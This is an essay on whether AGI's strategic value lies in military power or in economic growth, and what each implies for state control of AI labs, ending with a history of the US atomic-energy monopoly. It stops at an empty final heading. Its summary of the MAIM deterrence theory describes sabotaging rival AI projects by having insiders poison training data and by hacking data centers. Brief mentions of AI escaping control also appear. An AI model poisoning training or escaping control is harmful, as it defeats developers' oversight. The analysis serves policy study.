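# Does AGI's strategic value come from military power or economic growth, and what would each mean for state control of AI companies?

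## The two claims and the forms that state control can take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people can. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China lead the effort to build it. Governments buy from these companies and restrict where some of the technology can go. In 2026, governments have also begun to discuss owning shares in the companies.

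Much of that interest rests on the belief that AGI will greatly affect the power of states, which people hold for two different reasons. One is that AGI will win wars, or disarm an enemy before a war starts. The other is that it will automate research, industry and services, making its owner far more productive than anyone else. Writers often treat the two as one claim, but they call for different policies. A government that wants a weapon worries about secrecy and command, while one that wants a productive economy worries about whether hospitals, factories and banks use the technology.

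### The military claim

The military claim rests on three premises. First, AGI must be able to produce a capability that defeats or disarms a rival, either by acting directly (for example, in cyberspace) or by speeding up weapons science. Second, that capability must arrive too suddenly for rivals to copy it or adapt to it in time. Third, the state must be able to field it before they do, which depends on procurement and training as much as on software. If all three hold, the leading state gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecasts an overwhelming military advantage of this kind.

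Cyber attack is the usual example. Mitre (2025), a director at the research organization RAND, described a hypothetical AI company to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The company's next model could do the work of a million elite programmers. A state with such a model might find and exploit so many flaws in an enemy's networks that the enemy could not retaliate with a cyber attack of its own.

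The route through science is slower. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if by 2030 AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, detection science would be fifty years past where it had been expected to be when that submarine retired. These submarines carry nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden, so a state that could find them would have gone a long way toward disarming the United States. The example is hypothetical, and Pruet and colleagues concede that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

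Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* raises a good objection to the first premise, which is that no amount of reasoning can get an attacker around a well-prepared defense. A modern army disperses, hides, and trades territory for time. A perfect simulation might find the attack with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. The objection seems right for land warfare, but it is much weaker for cyber attack and submarine detection, where the defender's safety depends on staying hidden or on nobody finding the flaws in its systems.

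### The economic claim

The claim that AGI's strategic value comes from economic growth rests on three premises. First, AGI must replace human labor across enough of the economy that output grows with the stock of computing hardware, rather than mainly with the number of workers. Second, the country's own firms must deploy it widely. Third, the gains must build up at home faster than they spread abroad, because if every country grows at the same pace, none becomes more powerful relative to the rest.

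A stronger version adds that followers fall further behind each year, because wide deployment gives the leader experience that improves the technology, and the extra income buys more hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND modeling study (Sytsma, 2026), is named for this condition. The opposing view is that rivals invest and imitate until the early lead disappears, as they have with earlier technologies. The study's simulations produce both outcomes, depending on the assumptions, so they support the stronger version only as a possibility.

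Under the economic claim, AGI still leads to military power, but indirectly, because a much larger economy can build more ships and drones. History gives this claim some support. Pruet and colleagues write that broad technological advances and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. For example, the marine chronometer, built for commercial navigation, let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

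### How the claims come apart

Pruet and colleagues describe three ways in which AI capability might respond to added resources. They use these cases to study the incentive to attack a rival's AI program, but the cases also help to separate the two claims. If AI turns out "spiky", with extraordinary ability in only a few fields such as cybersecurity, the military claim could be true and the economic claim false. A state could disable its enemy's networks while its own construction firms and clinics carried on much as before. If capability improves gradually, no sudden weapon appears, but a country that adopts AI more thoroughly than its rivals could pull ahead of them over decades. If capability jumps across the board, both claims might hold. Even then, a military could be like a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut, as former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues in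 an interview, because a state can have the technology and fail to use it.

RAND's list of security problems makes a similar distinction. Mitre's testimony, which builds on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, lists five problems that AGI poses: wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts who gain the means to build dangerous weapons, artificial entities that act on their own, and instability as nations race. Wonder weapons fit the military claim most directly, because they would give a sudden advantage to whoever moves first. On systemic shifts, Mitre reads military history as showing that adopting a technology well has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. Another RAND publication distinguishes the race for military benefit from the race to adopt AI at scale in the economy.

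However, most of Mitre's examples of a systemic shift are military: whether hiding beats finding, whether precision beats mass, and whether commanders should centralize. A state with an unremarkable economy might win such a contest, so "systemic" does not mean "economic", even if both depend on adoption.

The other three problems matter because a government might restrict an AI model without believing either claim about national advantage. It might act because a terrorist could use the model or because the system might escape control. Tighter state control of an AI company is therefore not necessarily evidence for the military claim or the economic one. The motives can also conflict. In a June 2025 talk summarized in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For instance, seizing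 a lab to get a weapon sooner might well frighten rivals into racing harder.

### From reporting duties to ownership

Nationalization, in the ordinary sense, is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, with or without the owners' consent. A state has many ways of getting what it wants short of that. In rough order of strength:

1. Reporting duties give the state information. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. President Trump revoked the order before agencies had fully implemented it, as Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard* recounts.
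2. Procurement terms attach conditions to the state's money. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was over such terms, namely which military uses the company could refuse to allow.
3. Export controls limit whom a firm may sell to. A company can walk away from a contract but not from an export rule. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.
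4. Pre-release review puts the state between a finished model and its users. An executive order of June 2026 created a weak version, in which companies may volunteer to give the government access for 30 days before release. The order rejected compulsory licensing.
5. Compelled priority lets the state decide whose orders a firm fills first. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government this power, and in 2020 the Trump administration invoked it to make General Motors build ventilators.
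6. Minority stakes give the state a share of the profits and sometimes a vote. The US government has taken one in the chipmaker Intel. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, describes reported talks about stakes in OpenAI and other American labs.
7. Full ownership gives the state every decision and every loss. Britain took over its coal mines on these terms in 1947.

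The order is only rough because the size of a government's stake doesn't determine how much control it has. Management can ignore a government that holds a small stake without a board seat, whereas a compulsory review would let officials stop a product without owning any shares. A "golden share" gives the government a veto over major decisions even though its holding is trivial. The Cairo Review treats the real issue as authority, meaning who holds the model, who may release it, and who has the final say on its use. That seems a better guide to state control than how many shares the government owns.

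The term for the middle of this range comes from *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024), an essay co-written with Corin Katzke. Cheng and Katzke predicted, without recommending it, that national security concerns would lead the US government to tighten its control over AI labs step by step. They thought a single government takeover unlikely, mainly because Washington could probably meet its security goals without one. The companies that owned the leading labs were also worth more than a trillion dollars each, the labs were entangled with the rest of the business, and a takeover would remove the competition that had put America ahead. They set out thirteen groups of policy levers, including liaison officers inside labs, security clearances for researchers, caps on computing and board seats, and expected officials to combine these as circumstances demanded.

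The concept of soft nationalization has held up reasonably well, in that The Cairo Review describes it as already under way in 2026. However, it is unclear how little state involvement still counts. Most industries file reports and many sell to the government, but that alone is not soft nationalization. R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies "soft" to equity stakes and profit-sharing. The wider sense is more useful for comparing cases, as long as it means control over what a private company does (through rules, contracts, export controls or stakes) and not just contact with officials.

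China is also hard to place on this scale, because Beijing can already steer private firms through party channels, data rules, model registration and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing therefore has less need to seize them, and that a nationalized lab might lose its best researchers.

### When an asset is strategic

Calling a technology "strategic" does not settle what a state should do about it. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offered a way to make the word more precise:

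Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so that a firm, or a single branch of the military, has too little reason to take it into account. Ding and Dafoe use "nationalization" to mean how rivalrous the externality is between nations, that is, whether the gain goes to one country at the expense of its competitors or spreads to all of them. The term does not refer to state ownership. They rate aircraft engines as strategic on all three counts, and private companies build them in the United States.

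Because the factors are multiplied, a score near zero on any one of them makes the total low. Machine guns are important to an army, but nearly any country can make or buy them, so they need no attention from the top of government. A new brewing technique might be hard for competitors to match yet add nothing to national power. Basic medical research is important and firms underinvest in it, but its benefits spread easily to other countries. The formula measures how much more attention an asset needs from the state, not how powerful the asset is. Even nuclear weapons may therefore score low on externality, because states have already taken full charge of them.

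Ding and Dafoe describe three forms of the externality. In the cumulative form, high barriers to entry protect whoever is ahead, as with aircraft engines. In the infrastructure form, benefits spill across a whole economy or military and the inventor captures only a fraction of them, as with railroads. In the dependency form, a rival can cut off something essential, as Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in the First World War. They find all three in AI but treat the infrastructure form as central, which fits the economic claim better than the military one. It is also a reason for states to try subsidies, standards and help with adoption before ownership.

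The forms of state control can conflict. American firms held about half the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Export controls could exploit China's dependence on that equipment, but they could also shift sales to European and Japanese competitors and weaken the market position that made the controls effective. Ding and Dafoe warn against jumping from the finding that an asset is strategic to an industrial policy for it, and jumping to a state takeover would be even rasher.

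### What ownership would add

Both claims depend on excludability, meaning how far the holder of an advantage can keep others from getting it. Excludability varies greatly between technologies. Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth fighters which found that much of the necessary knowledge is held within organizations, so a rival cannot get it by stealing blueprints or even by kidnapping engineers. By contrast, an AI model's trained parameters are a file, and a thief who copies the file has the model, though running it at scale still takes hardware. Secrecy also does not prevent independent discovery. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, until outside researchers described it in the open literature. Whether an AI lead would last any longer is an empirical question, and China's openly published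 models are direct evidence on it.

The test for nationalization in each case is whether owning the company would give the state something that buying from it, taxing it or regulating it would not. Excludability alone does not meet this test, because a state may be able to protect an advantage it does not own.

If the military claim is right, the state wants to use AGI and keep it from rivals. It can buy access from a contractor and require security clearances and secrecy. Ownership adds something if the company refuses, if the law cannot compel it, or if a commercial business cannot keep the secret. If the economic claim is right, the value could be rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep an asset in use. The state can tax a share of rent, so ownership adds something only if it captures income that a tax would miss. The value could also be the growth that comes from millions of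 firms using AGI in their own work. Owning the lab would help little with that, because the government would still have to get those firms to adopt the technology.

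## The forecast of a government AGI project: AGI as a war-winning weapon

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the military claim in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, because whoever led in it could defeat everyone else. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

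### From faster research to a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He expects AGI to lead to it quickly because AGI could do AI research. Superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, and if they worked on weapons, they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army that started with horses and rifles would have tanks within a couple of years, and supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

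Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence that such a lead decides wars. He credits the US-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, so an attacker would normally have needed three to five times as many troops. The coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided result.

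He extends the claim even to nuclear powers. Better sensors might locate the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Swarms of mouse-sized drones might slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and a few months might be enough if AI improved very fast.

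Aschenbrenner connects AGI's military power to state control in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*. He argues that a startup can't protect a superintelligent model from Chinese spies, and that any American lead would disappear without that protection. He also thinks it absurd for a chief executive to command what would be the country's most powerful weapon, and suggests that such a person might be able to overthrow the government. He expects commercial competition to push labs to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. He presents all this mainly as a forecast of what the government will do, whether or not it does it well.

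Aschenbrenner makes the economic claim too. Once robots can do physical work, he thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year, and within a decade the leader's economy would dwarf everyone else's. But this claim adds very little to his case for state control, because his concerns about spies, an executive with a superweapon and a reckless race don't depend on it. If only the economic claim were true, the argument about command would fail, since high productivity is not a reason to put a company under military command. The argument about theft would be weaker, because states also protect commercial secrets but don't usually move the staff to a guarded site to do so. Only the argument about safety is independent of both claims. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop the civilian uses once the initial danger has passed.

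He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027. The June 2026 executive order rejected compulsory licensing, which is evidence against his forecast, but it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

### What a disarming strike would need

The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological gap can decide a conventional war against a non-nuclear state, but it supports less than Aschenbrenner concludes from it. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's lead consisted of equipment its members had already built and trained with. China and Russia, by contrast, have a second-strike capability, meaning they can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one.

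In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to remove an enemy's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, disable the command systems that would order their launch, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched in response. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these reliable, though they stress how uncertain the subject is.

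Submarines are probably the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, from detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and from satellites that pick up slight wakes on the surface. But the attacker would need to find every submarine at once, since one can carry up to 200 warheads. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because the Soviets were slow to adapt, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

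Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and finding a truck in a large set of images is the kind of task AI does well. The system wouldn't need the truck's exact position, because an attacker could cover a small enough search area with nuclear warheads. Defenders can respond with nets over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI.

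Missile defense has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into a city or sending it into a port by underwater drone.

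AI seems most likely to make a difference against command systems, since an attacker could hack them. But some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, and nuclear states run several networks on different software. Destroying the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union designed a system to trigger retaliation automatically. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might delay a response while other weapons destroyed their targets.

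James Fearon, a political scientist, makes a more general objection in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. AGI might produce better simulations, but those would rest on assumptions about forces that the enemy is trying to hide, and there would be no test data to check them against. A president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because a computer had estimated that the strike would work, and I find it hard to imagine many leaders doing this.

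### Whether AI could make the strike affordable

The best case on the other side is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, by Govind Pimpale (2026) of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. He lists six requirements. The attacker must prevent the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would let a country with a large AI lead work on all six at once.

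To find submarines, Pimpale proposes large constellations of satellites that would use radar to detect wakes and lasers to detect hulls as deep as 200 meters. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors, placed in orbit beforehand, would shoot down surviving missiles. On the taboo, he argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce a disarming strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands.

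The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. In Pimpale's illustration, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, so the defense loses money on every exchange. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defense would have the advantage, but that would take a hundredfold cut. The tenfold saving he forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, where the two sides break even, and cheap decoys could then give the attacker the advantage again.

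A tenfold saving is possible, but Pimpale's evidence for it is also incomplete. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. If AI eliminated all of those costs, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 percent of what they spend now, which is a two- or threefold saving. The rest would have to come from manufacturing and parts, where Pimpale does give a reason to expect savings. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the makers spread design and testing costs over few units. He also expects larger savings on military products, which carry heavy paperwork and security costs.

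How much this matters depends on how complete a strike has to be. Many academic deterrence theorists think destroying 90 percent of an enemy's warheads achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long considered it worthwhile to limit the damage, since losing two cities is far less bad than losing twenty. If the government is right, AI could change the balance of power well before anyone could carry out a perfect strike, by making threats to escalate more credible.

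Whether AGI would make a disarming strike possible depends mainly on how fast AI improves. Fearon's countermeasures and Winter-Levy's both assume that the threatened state has time to use them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons protect a state only temporarily, and that states without a comparable AI base will not improve their forces fast enough to stay safe. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that their conclusion might change if AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. They also point out that rivals could see a country filling the ocean with sensors and respond, but might not notice that it had become much better at analyzing data it already had. A reliable disarming strike seems unlikely if progress is gradual, but I am much less sure if progress is very fast, particularly about hacking and intelligence analysis.

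If deterrence holds, it also limits the economic claim. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they can't make North Korea give up anything it considers vital. Fearon concludes that even enormous growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Such growth could still matter a great deal in disputes over less vital interests, and against most countries, which have no nuclear weapons.

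### From invention to usable weapons

Even if AGI compresses a century of invention as Aschenbrenner forecasts, armies must still build the new weapons before they can fight with them. Fearon gives the example of an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People must then set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces must make thousands of further decisions about how to use the drones. People in these organizations disagree and hold information that others lack, and more intelligence does not automatically fix this. Winter-Levy likewise expects testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind even an overnight breakthrough, especially when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

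Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories. This may be right, but it makes his military claim depend on the economic one. The billions of drones and the thousands of interceptors per missile would require an industrial boom. So would Pimpale's satellites, at least in part, although he thinks cheaper engineering could achieve much without better robots. Fearon, though more skeptical, similarly suggests that the most important military benefits may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defense industry far more efficient. In that case, taking over a lab would give a government only a small part of what it needed.

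Some attacks need little or no production. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's military by hacking alone, before anyone had deployed them widely. Fearon accepts that a one-sided ability to disable an opponent's communications and targeting could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while. This version of the military claim depends least on economic growth, and it gives a state the clearest reason to care about who holds the model itself.

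### Sabotage by rivals

A rival might attack before it knows whether AGI can defeat its nuclear forces. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike would have failed.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this fear. They call the theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence is in danger whether the rival controls the system or loses control of it, so it has a strong reason to disable the project first. It would probably start with spying. Then it might recruit or blackmail insiders to corrupt the training data, so that the finished model was mediocre for no apparent reason. If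 that failed, it could hack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the data centers. Once every great power understands this threat, none should try for a monopoly.

The paper uses the theory to argue against an American Manhattan Project. It describes a desert compound full of AI chips, easy to see by satellite and easy to attack, and predicts that China would act long before the project succeeded. Burying the data centers would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

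I think the theory is right that a public bid for dominance would be dangerous, but I'm less convinced that it describes a stable peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on threats of missile strikes alone, which would be much more likely than sabotage to start a war. Aschenbrenner's project would make this situation more likely, since keeping out spies and hackers is one of its main purposes. Rivals would also need to distinguish an attempt at superintelligence from an ordinary commercial training run, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections. And a government that trusted its submarines to survive an attack would have less reason to risk a war over a data center.

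Under the theory, a private company on the verge of superintelligence could still face sabotage, because it would alarm China even if Washington had no part in it. But a government takeover would remove any doubt about the project's purpose, and China might act sooner as a result. A lab that foreign states want to sabotage also needs its own government's help to defend itself. The threat therefore gives the state reason to protect labs without taking them over.

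### Contractors as an alternative to seizure

Even if the military claim is true, the state may not need to own the labs, because private companies already build American bombers and nuclear submarines. The government vets the workers, classifies the designs and decides who may buy the product. Aschenbrenner writes that the project he forecasts need not be literal nationalization and that the labs might deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. But he also expects the labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, and their core researchers to move to a secure site, which would be a very strong form of soft nationalization.

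One objection is that even this would be more than the state needs. Stealth bombers depend on jet engines, steel and computers, but the government leaves most of the industries that make these things in private hands. It can do so because knowing how a jet engine works isn't enough to build a stealth bomber. The secrets are in the last few stages of production, so the state guards those and leaves the rest fairly open. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the state oversees. If an AI model is more like a jet engine than a nuclear weapon, it becomes a weapon only when a military combines it with classified data, sensors and munitions. The state could then protect that combination without taking over the lab.

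The counter-reply is that a general model can't be divided in this way. Boeing can sell an airliner to anyone and a fighter only to the government because they are different machines. But the skill that lets a model find flaws in a bank's software so the bank can fix them also lets it find flaws in an enemy's network. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, write that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Adapting a model to a particular job also costs much less than training it, so a thief who copied the trained model would have the expensive part. Secrecy would then have to cover the lab's main commercial product.

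This seems right about theft but less so about access. A company can keep the model on its own servers and sell only its answers. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are, and give the government a version with fewer restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend such safeguards against terrorists. Users find ways around them, but they still partly separate the civilian product from the military one. Aschenbrenner's own plan needs something similar, since he wants to reserve the military uses for the government while companies sell the civilian ones.

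A company might refuse to cooperate, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 showed, but the law may already give the government considerable power over companies. The Defense Production Act also lets the government control the distribution of essential materials, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. The government might in effect ban anyone else from training the most advanced models by directing scarce computing power to its own project, without taking ownership of any company. It is unclear whether courts and Congress would allow this.

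On secrecy, Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. That help can include intelligence warnings, background checks and guards, which the government can provide without owning the company.

Aschenbrenner's point about command is harder to address with a contract. He observes that private companies make components for American nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. An AI lab necessarily possesses the finished model because it trains the model itself. If that model could disarm a great power, a contract would leave the means to do so on a private company's computers, so the state would want physical control of the model and the hardware that runs it. Fearon replies that if AGI had such powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough to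 trust even one's own government with them. I think this is a good reason to worry about a government project, but it isn't a reason to trust a chief executive more. The argument for government possession is strongest if superintelligence arrives so fast that nuclear deterrence might fail. If AI improves slowly enough for rivals to adapt, it is much harder to see what the state would gain by owning the lab instead of hiring it as a contractor under secrecy rules.

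## Atomic energy: a state monopoly that loosened as civilian uses grew

The US government has taken ownership of a whole technology for military reasons before. From 1946 to 1964 it owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, and until 1954 no company could own a commercial power reactor. The call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI refers to the start of this history, but the later part is just as relevant to AI. Once the government expected a civilian industry, it gave up much of its ownership but kept tight control over what that industry did.

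### What Congress put in state hands

Plutonium and enriched uranium are fissile, meaning their atoms can sustain the chain reaction that drives both reactors and bombs. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made all fissile material the property of a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Existing owners would get compensation and might get permission to keep using their material. The Act also made the Commission the sole owner of the plants that produced fissile material, and made it a crime for anyone else to own one. It exempted research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.

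Congress was less strict about uranium ore, which needs extensive processing before it can be used in a weapon. Private miners needed a license to sell or ship ore once they had mined it. The Commission could offer them guaranteed prices or take over their deposits in return for compensation.

Patent rules depended on what an invention was for. If it was useful only for making fissile material or weapons, nobody could patent it, and Congress revoked any existing patent. If it had other uses too, the owner kept the patent but couldn't enforce it against weapons work, fissile production or nuclear research. For civilian uses, the Commission could license an essential patent to other companies, which then paid the owner a reasonable royalty. Congress promised compensation for the rights it revoked.

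Research was freer, at least on paper. Congress told the Commission to fund work at universities and companies, and to supply fissile material for independent research in amounts too small for a bomb. But Congress also created "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission cleared the data for publication. This applied no matter who produced the data or paid for the work, and anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. A company that designed a power reactor with its own money would have found its design classified. It couldn't have got a license to run the reactor either, because Congress barred licenses for any activity that produced fissile material, and uranium reactors make plutonium as they run.

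### Why a monopoly was the easy choice

Very little of this was nationalization in the usual sense, because the government already owned most of the property. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, had been a government project from the start, and Congress told the president to transfer its plants, materials and patents to the Commission. The handover in January 1947 also moved thousands of military personnel, government workers and contractors' employees, according to the Nuclear Museum. The compensation rules mattered mostly for patents, ore and any privately held fissile material.

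There was also no business to disrupt, since nobody was selling atomic electricity. Truman's *Special Message to the Congress on Atomic Energy* (1945) suggested that the discovery of how to release atomic energy might some day prove more revolutionary than the wheel. Congress wrote into the 1946 Act that the effects of civilian use "cannot now be determined" and that the law would need revision. For the next several years, the value of atomic energy was almost entirely military. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), an official Department of Energy history, reports that the country devoted nearly all its atomic resources to weapons between 1946 and 1952. Uranium was too scarce to spare any for civilian power reactors.

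Fissile material was also easy to track. Making it took plants too large to hide. In fiscal year 1964, the government's three enrichment sites were using 5,250 megawatts of electricity, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *The Atomic Energy Program—1964*. Because a gram of plutonium can only be in one place, the Commission could limit how much each laboratory received and send inspectors to check that it was still there.

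Owning the material therefore cost the government little, because it was the only large customer, had already paid for the plants, and would have had to pay for the material anyway.

### Private companies in government plants

Congress allowed the Commission to hire companies to produce fissile material in government plants, an arrangement usually called government-owned, contractor-operated. The contractors had to accept frequent inspections and security rules, and they couldn't subcontract work without permission. The president decided each year how much material they would make. Anyone who needed restricted data first had to pass an investigation by the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

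Companies did development work on the same terms. Westinghouse, for example, worked on an aircraft carrier reactor at Bettis, a Commission-owned laboratory in Pennsylvania. The contractors' workers could even strike, and the Commission's contractor-operated sites lost 0.17 percent of working time to strikes, according to its report for 1964.

Owning the plant still gave the government more control than an ordinary purchase contract would have. It could replace a contractor and keep the plant, and the contractor couldn't use the plant to serve another customer. An equivalent for AI would be a government data center where a lab's staff trained and ran a state-owned model. This would answer Aschenbrenner's worry about leaving a superweapon on a company's computers, and the government wouldn't have to buy the company.

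However, a lab's staff would keep their knowledge, and the lab could use it to train a similar model on its own machines. Congress closed this gap for atomic energy by banning private production.

### From private reactors to private fuel

In February 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress to let companies own and operate reactors under license. In his message, quoted in Davis (2013), *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, he wrote that economic atomic power had seemed very remote in 1946 but was now "clearly in sight". He also wanted the Commission to supply fuel and services at prices that covered the government's costs. He proposed to widen private patent rights but require owners to license essential inventions to competitors for at least five years. Otherwise the few companies that had worked inside the secret program might have used their head start to keep everyone else out. A government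 that brought one or two AI labs into a classified project would create the same problem.

Many Democrats objected that the bill would "give away" technology that the public had paid for. After more than six months of debate, including one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act let companies own reactors while the Commission kept ownership of the fuel, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*.

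Private industry was slow to take up the offer. At Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the government owned the reactor, while the Duquesne Light Company provided the site and the turbines and bought the power. The Commission then invited companies to build and own reactors, offering to lend them fuel and charge only for what they burned. None of the four proposals it received strictly followed its criteria, and two asked for a government project with some help from industry. In 1957 Congress also had to promise $500 million in accident coverage beyond what private insurers would provide.

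The Commission faced what Holl and colleagues call the Shippingport dilemma. The more it helped, the more each plant became a government project, but if it helped less, it lost influence over how the technology developed. A commercial market eventually developed, and by early 1964 the Jersey Central Power & Light Company had chosen nuclear power over fossil fuels for a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, which it planned to build without financial help from the Commission.

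That August, Johnson (1964), in his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said that compulsory state ownership of nuclear fuel no longer suited a growing civilian industry. The new law allowed private ownership at once and required it for power reactor fuel after June 30, 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission had asked for the change, partly because continued government ownership of the fuel in every power reactor might have tied up three or four billion dollars in enriched uranium by 1980. From 1969 the Commission would enrich customers' uranium for a fee, which it expected would help American companies sell reactors abroad.

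The government kept its powers over the material. In the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), the U.S. Congress stated that private ownership did not reduce the Commission's responsibility for security and safety. Owners still needed licenses, and exports still required an agreement with the foreign government. The government also kept ownership of the enrichment plants. The law still names the Commission as "exclusive owner" of production plants, but the text in CounselStack's *Production facilities* exempts any plant the Commission licenses.

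### What drove the loosening

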